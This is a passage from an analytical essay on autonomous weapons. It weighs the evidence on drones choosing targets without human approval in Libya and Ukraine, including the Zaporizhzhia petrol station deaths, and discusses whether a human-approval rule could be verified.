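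Other outlets were more careful. NPR's story, carried by KPBS as *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own*, notes that the Panel did not explicitly report any deaths, though the headline is less restrained. The New York Times put "may have" in its headline and sought comment from the United Nations, which declined, and from STM, which did not reply. James Vincent of *The Verge* wrote a useful corrective, reprinted in Rešlová, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case published by the ICRC. But even he wrote that Haftar's forces, rather than the Pantsirs, had suffered the "significant casualties". Dujardin, the most thorough sceptic, began by saying that the UN had affirmed a killing on 27 March.

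### A first, or more of the same

Kallenborn thought the Panel "heavily implies, but does not state" that a drone had chosen and harmed people on its own. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), he said that nobody knew whether the Kargu-2 had attacked people autonomously, only that it could. He thought this capability was enough to show that campaigners' worries were not science fiction. Stop Killer Robots went further in *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, declaring that the UN had revealed the use of autonomous weapons and calling on states to negotiate prohibitions and regulations urgently. Its quotation also omits the piloted aircraft, though an ellipsis marks the omission.

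Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but told *The Verge* that "we don't necessarily know if it was." McDonald is right on the published evidence, and Kallenborn's more careful statements are compatible with his. The campaign's statement offers Libya as proof of what such a drone had already done, though its case for a treaty could rest on what these drones may soon do.

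Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations doubted that the episode was news. She told The New York Times that armed forces had used loitering munitions in several conflicts and that manufacturers had long claimed some could act autonomously. The Panel's list of weapons reaching the GNA supports her view, since it includes a Harpy, identified in April 2020, that drew far less attention.

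Kallenborn replied that the type of target matters. He told *The Verge* that a Harpy will ignore a child walking down a street because the child isn't carrying a powerful radar, but software that classifies images might mistake the child for a soldier. Franke is right that autonomous attacks were not new in 2020. But if the Kargu-2 did select people by their appearance, it was targeting people rather than objects, and the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that do so. In August 2021 the ICRC told the CCW's expert group that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for limited periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. An unsupervised drone pursuing retreating fighters would have clearly departed from that practice.

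Nasu considers the argument over a first death misguided and asks instead whether the drone could be used lawfully and whether it was. Like Schmitt and Thurnher, he thinks a commander need not approve each target if the drone operates where civilians are unlikely to be, and he applies this to human targets too. Retreating troops are a harder case, because a camera might detect that a man has dropped his rifle, but not that he is unconscious or bleeding internally. Nasu writes that using a weapon while knowing it cannot avoid attacking the wounded or surrendering may amount to an illegal order to give no quarter. The Panel did not allege that anyone had used the Kargu-2 unlawfully.

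*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls it "impossible to say" whether the attack crossed a threshold. UNIDIR wanted states to stop arguing over the label and study the incident before the CCW's review conference that December. It also wanted them to develop rules for weapons between "automatic" and "autonomous", ways to certify that such weapons are reliable, and safeguards against malign use. The commentary predicts that the drones would have failed "constantly" in such a complex setting, but this is conjecture because nobody has published data on how the Kargus performed in Libya.

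### The same drone from outside

Kallenborn's most important point for regulation, made to *The Verge*, was that a "Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." A soldier on the ground sees a quadcopter dive in either case. UNIDIR adds that even taking a captured drone apart will not always reveal what it can do.

The definition adopted in Geneva in September 2026 covers weapons "capable of" choosing and attacking targets, so an inspector could in principle apply it by testing a drone and its software. Such tests can't establish whether a person approved the target of a particular strike, which is what a rule requiring per-target approval depends on. Radio intercepts would help only a little, because a drone may transmit video to an operator who approves nothing, and a drone that has gone silent may be attacking a truck that someone marked a minute earlier. The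 best evidence would be the control station's recordings and the mission settings, which the attacker holds. An honest government could keep these records and show them to investigators, but one that had broken the rule could withhold or alter them.

Wreckage can settle whether a human approved a drone's target when the drone had no means of receiving an order after launch. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found no antenna in the remains of a Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. A Kargu-2 has a radio link whether or not its operators approve each target, so finding the link in its wreckage would not settle the question.

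## Ukraine: from holding a marked target to choosing one

The war in Ukraine has left far more wreckage and testimony than the fighting in Libya did. The most common attack drone there is a small aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from its camera. In July, a Pentagon official estimated that Ukraine will build 6 to 7 million of these first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2026, according to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*. Most need one radio signal for the pilot's commands and another for the video, and both armies jam these signals. Even without jamming, the video can break up in the last seconds before the drone reaches its target, because trees, buildings and hills come between the descending drone and the pilot's antenna.

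Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable instead, which nobody can jam. But the cable's weight reduces the payload and flying time, according to Kateryna Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), a study for the American think tank CSIS. Both armies have adopted terminal guidance, which avoids this extra weight.

Software on the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood, can keep the drone on a target that its operator has marked. The operator flies the drone by video until a vehicle appears on the screen, then marks the vehicle. The software searches each new frame for the same moving patch of contrast and corrects the course to stay on it. If the link drops, the operator can no longer see the target or call off the attack, but the software keeps steering with images from the drone's camera until the drone hits.

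Bondar points out that the basic Molniya's software does not classify what it follows. It cannot tell an armoured car from an ambulance, so only the person who marks the target can judge what it is. Software this simple could also switch from the marked vehicle to another that crosses its path, and the drone would then hit something nobody had chosen.

### Who picks the target

Press reports and makers use the word "autonomous" for three different arrangements. In the Molniya attack just described, a person marks the target and software then keeps tracking it, so a human approves each target. A human also approves each target for a Ukrainian interceptor that hunts Russia's Shahed attack drones. Ukraine's defence ministry says the system automates 95% of the interception, but the operator still selects the target and gives the command to engage, according to Chomsky, in *Ukraine scales autonomous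 interceptor drones able to engage Shahed-type UAVs*.

Software can also draw a box around something it has recognised and propose it as a target for a person to confirm. A person still approves each target, but the value of that approval depends on what they can see. *«Знайшов – уразив»*, Martyshchenko's October 2026 report for Radio Svoboda, quotes one person as saying "You may not even see this target," while the AI spots it from a kilometre away and puts a square on it. Someone who confirms a square without being able to see what is in it is in much the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003.

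A person can also set an area and a target class, and let the software pick the particular object. This is class-level approval, as with the Harpy, but a camera can recognise many more kinds of target than a radar seeker can.

### Where the named drones belong

ZALA Aero, the maker of Russia's Lancet loitering munition, says it has hit fast naval drones, and Russian reports describe increasingly capable target recognition. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike told CSIS that the flight path looked human-piloted. A Lancet operator said in an interview that he can switch on an aid called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job" on the final approach. By then, Bondar explains, people at a ground station have selected the target and sent its coordinates and picture to the munition. The best evidence therefore indicates that the Lancet holds a target chosen by a person.

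The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes the TFL-1, a guidance module for drones. Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, whose 58th Brigade has used it since March 2025, told UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, that it helps his crews "acquire, and strike targets" despite jamming. His account is based on field use, but he is a satisfied customer speaking to a friendly publication. His description is consistent with terminal guidance and doesn't indicate that the module chooses targets by itself.

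The Bumblebee is made by Swift Beat, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's venture. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, a summary of reporting by The New York Times, describes a drone that can be pointed at a target and still hit it after losing contact with its pilot. In March 2026, soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said that the drone can also pick out a specific target from a database, lock on to it and work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). "Without a pilot" may refer only to the last seconds of flight, so it is unclear whether anyone has let a Bumblebee choose its own target.

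Russia's V2U is the strongest candidate for a drone that chooses its own targets. Those Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, but those recovered in October and November had no means of communication, according to Bondar. Nobody could have marked a target for the later drones in flight. The V2U also carries a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer, and reportedly runs image-recognition software that can pick out vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

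The best-known V2U attack is weaker evidence than Bondar suggests. On 24 May 2025, seven of the drones circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived towards cars and people in the market, according to a Ukrainian observer cited by Calibre Defence. Bondar writes that the drones had left a planned mission after detecting the crowd. But Calibre Defence also reports that Ukrainian intelligence had found a radio relay in the V2U, and examples recovered that summer still had modems. An operator could therefore have picked the market, and a witness on the ground could not have known whether the drones had departed from their plan.

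### Hit rates and scale

Reliable hit rates are scarce. In 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reported that strikes with autonomous navigation were three to four times more likely to succeed. It also reported that software could now recognise targets from an average of one kilometre away in combat and up to two kilometres in good conditions, compared with 300 metres before.

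A Ukrainian test reported in September 2026 had clearer rules. Seven companies each had up to three attempts to send a drone two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies made the two hits needed to pass, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI*.

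Three attempts give little evidence about any one module. If a module hits with probability *p* each time, it passes with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*), so one that hits half the time has an even chance of passing, and one that hits 70% of the time has about a 78% chance. The group's result is more informative, because if all seven modules hit only half the time, the chance of six or more passing would be about 6%. The published scenario includes no decoys or civilian vehicles, so the test did not measure how well the software distinguishes them from targets.

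The ministry also said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but gave no starting figure. Ukrainian forces use more than 70 AI systems to strike targets, and over 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026). Bondar cites about 2,200 Russian launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the Lancet. She says every mass-produced Molniya comes with basic AI, so terminal guidance was already routine by then.

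### When the scene changes after the mark

Longer lock-on ranges leave more time between a person's decision and the impact. At an assumed speed of 20 metres per second, a drone hits 15 seconds after a person marks a target 300 metres ahead of it. The delay is 50 seconds at one kilometre, long enough for someone to walk 70 metres, and 100 seconds at two kilometres.

Artillery crews accept a similar delay, since they cannot recall a shell, and few people would deny that someone approved the attack. But a shell lands roughly where the crew aimed it, so they have had a chance to consider what is there. A drone follows its target, so if a marked truck pulls up beside a bus full of civilians, the drone will hit it there, in a place the operator had not seen when approving the attack.

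An operator who has lost the link will not find out if the attack becomes unlawful, so the duty to call it off offers no protection. The judgement made when marking the truck must therefore cover everywhere the truck could go before impact. That is easy enough on an empty road with 15 seconds left. When the truck is two kilometres away and heading for a village, the operator is in effect approving an area and a time as well as an object. A limit on the time between mark and impact would distinguish these cases, which a rule requiring only a mark would not.

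### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian Molniya drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, scattering fragments, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). The drone killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August, The New York Times reported that an experimental AI system had guided the drone without an operator.

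According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators had examined the wreckage of that drone and of other Molniyas that struck the city. They found cameras and Jetson Orin modules but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal drone had been flying in a group of about six, and they said none was transmitting. The module was not encrypted, so they could read it. It held terrain images, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that they said showed which kinds of target the software had been trained to recognise and attack.

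According to the investigators, people programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, where its software was meant to choose a final target, probably the propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there.

Outsiders could confirm only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones from the attack, and the reporters photographed the module in each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The company denied selling them in Russia but said resellers offer them widely. The newspaper's article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and only Ukrainian experts are known to have read the code.

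The claim that software was choosing the target depends on that code, because the missing antenna only rules out approval after launch. A drone without an antenna might be flying to a fixed point. Matching terrain images is also old technology. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* notes that American Tomahawk cruise missiles did it in the 1980s.

The timing gives the Ukrainian account some support. Three days before the deaths, *Kremlin Employing AI-Controlled Attack, Recce Drones Over Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that Russia had begun using an autonomous Molniya on a large scale in the region. Ukraine had also found similar wreckage before the attack, so its experts did not come up with the idea to explain these deaths.

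Requiring a person to approve each target might have changed less than the headlines imply. People had already chosen this station, and the question of whether they could lawfully attack it would have been the same with a pilot at the controls. A person therefore approved the target if the station counts as the target, but if the target was a tank, the software was to choose it. With a working video link, an operator could have confirmed the tank or called off the attack on seeing customers nearby.

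But an operator willing to send a drone to a petrol station in a city might well have approved the tank as a target too. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025), an account of Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson, describes a drone following a 23-year-old woman on a bicycle for nearly 300 metres before dropping a munition that wounded her.

Approving a propane tank as the target would not have kept the drone away from the wall either. A pilot with good video might have steered around the building, but only while in control of the drone. If it had lost its link and kept following a marked tank, it could have hit the same wall. A limit on target classes would have applied more directly. Under the ICRC's proposal, an autonomous weapon could not attack propane tanks at a petrol station, because they are not military objectives by nature.

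### Crimea and the autumn of 2026

Ukraine has also tested a drone that chooses its own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed as defence minister in July 2026, described it in an interview published on 31 July. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) reports that the drone has no radio connection to a pilot and that Ukraine has tried it in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea but has not mass-produced it. Meduza found no reports of deaths from these tests. The published accounts do not specify a target class or search area, so outsiders cannot judge the risk to civilians.

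Fedorov is well placed to know about the tests, but he is also an enthusiast who named this weapon among the technologies he might work on in the private sector. Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. If Fedorov's description is accurate, the tests either had an exemption or broke the rule.

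Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told *New Scientist* that in 2024 ten quadcopters near Bakhmut had searched for targets with no link to an operator and killed Russian soldiers. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Crews later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. Kyiv has not confirmed the story, which rests on Kokhanovskyy's word.

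The evidence from the autumn adds more about terminal guidance than about machines choosing targets. In November Molfar and AIN reported that Russian manufacturers and researchers were developing long-range drones and cruise missiles that would find and attack targets without a person. In August Ukrainian intelligence had found a Jetson Orin module in a new Russian cruise missile, but it could have been there for navigation.

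### Necessity, habit and the case for a rule

Ukraine's defence ministry says that AI makes strikes more effective while a human still makes the decision to strike. This is accurate for a drone that keeps tracking a vehicle its pilot has marked. Terminal guidance may also reduce stray hits, because an FPV drone that loses contact with its pilot in the final seconds can come down anywhere along its path. Neither army has published figures that would test this.

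Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, calls the human-in-the-loop framework "a nonsensical argument". In an interview with UNITED24 Media, he raised the same worry as Bode and Watts, that operators under pressure defer to the machine. This is a serious objection to software that proposes targets, but a weaker one when the operator finds and marks the vehicle without the software's help, because there is no suggestion to defer to.

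Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, worries more about habit. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), he argues that commanders may come to see removing the human as a practical necessity before their superiors approve it, and that a software update can change what a weapon does within a week. One reply is that tracking a patch of contrast is a different technical task from recognising a propane tank, so using the first capability does not produce the second.

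The record gives Mako some support. According to Nover's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Bondar said in March 2025 that "killer robots" were not yet deployed in Ukraine. Thirteen months later she judged that Russia had probably used one. The Molniya at first followed marked targets, but by July 2026 it reportedly had a version that chose them. Still, jamming gave both armies a reason to adopt each capability, so weapons that choose targets might have come without weapons that follow marked ones.

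Others argue that military need will override any rule. In an interview for Kramer's *Enter the killer robots*, Fedorov said that "autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons" and that countries that have them "will be protected". Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law, which sells guidance modules, told LB.ua that the development of autonomous weapons can no longer be stopped. Hoskins, despite his doubts about human control, expects a country facing an existential threat to use whatever means it can.

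They may be right about what armies will do, but that does not make it lawful. States wrote humanitarian law to cover even wars of survival, and its rules already allow for military need. Fedorov's comparison also weakens his argument, since states have limited nuclear weapons by treaty.

The argument from need is also stronger at long range than near the front. Terminal guidance already deals with much of the jamming near the front, provided that someone can see a target to mark. The flight instructor Roman Svitan told Komersant Ukrainian that letting the software choose is more useful at long range, where the operator often cannot see the target. An army could meet part of that need by limiting the software to narrow classes of target, such as air defences or aircraft on military airfields. Fedorov's aides told Kramer that the technology was focused mostly on military equipment, not soldiers.

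Mako sees the reported deaths near Bakhmut as a reason for states to agree on "clear, verifiable limits", though he prefers standards for testing and accountability to a binding total ban. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, also sees a need for clarity. One objection is that the law already forbids attacks on civilians, and a state that ignores it may ignore a new rule too.

A new rule would be more useful if it made violations easier to prove. Mako fears that autonomy will make them harder to prove, because a drone without a link may leave no operator's log or video. In Zaporizhzhia, however, investigators found a list of target types, which they could read only because the module was not encrypted.
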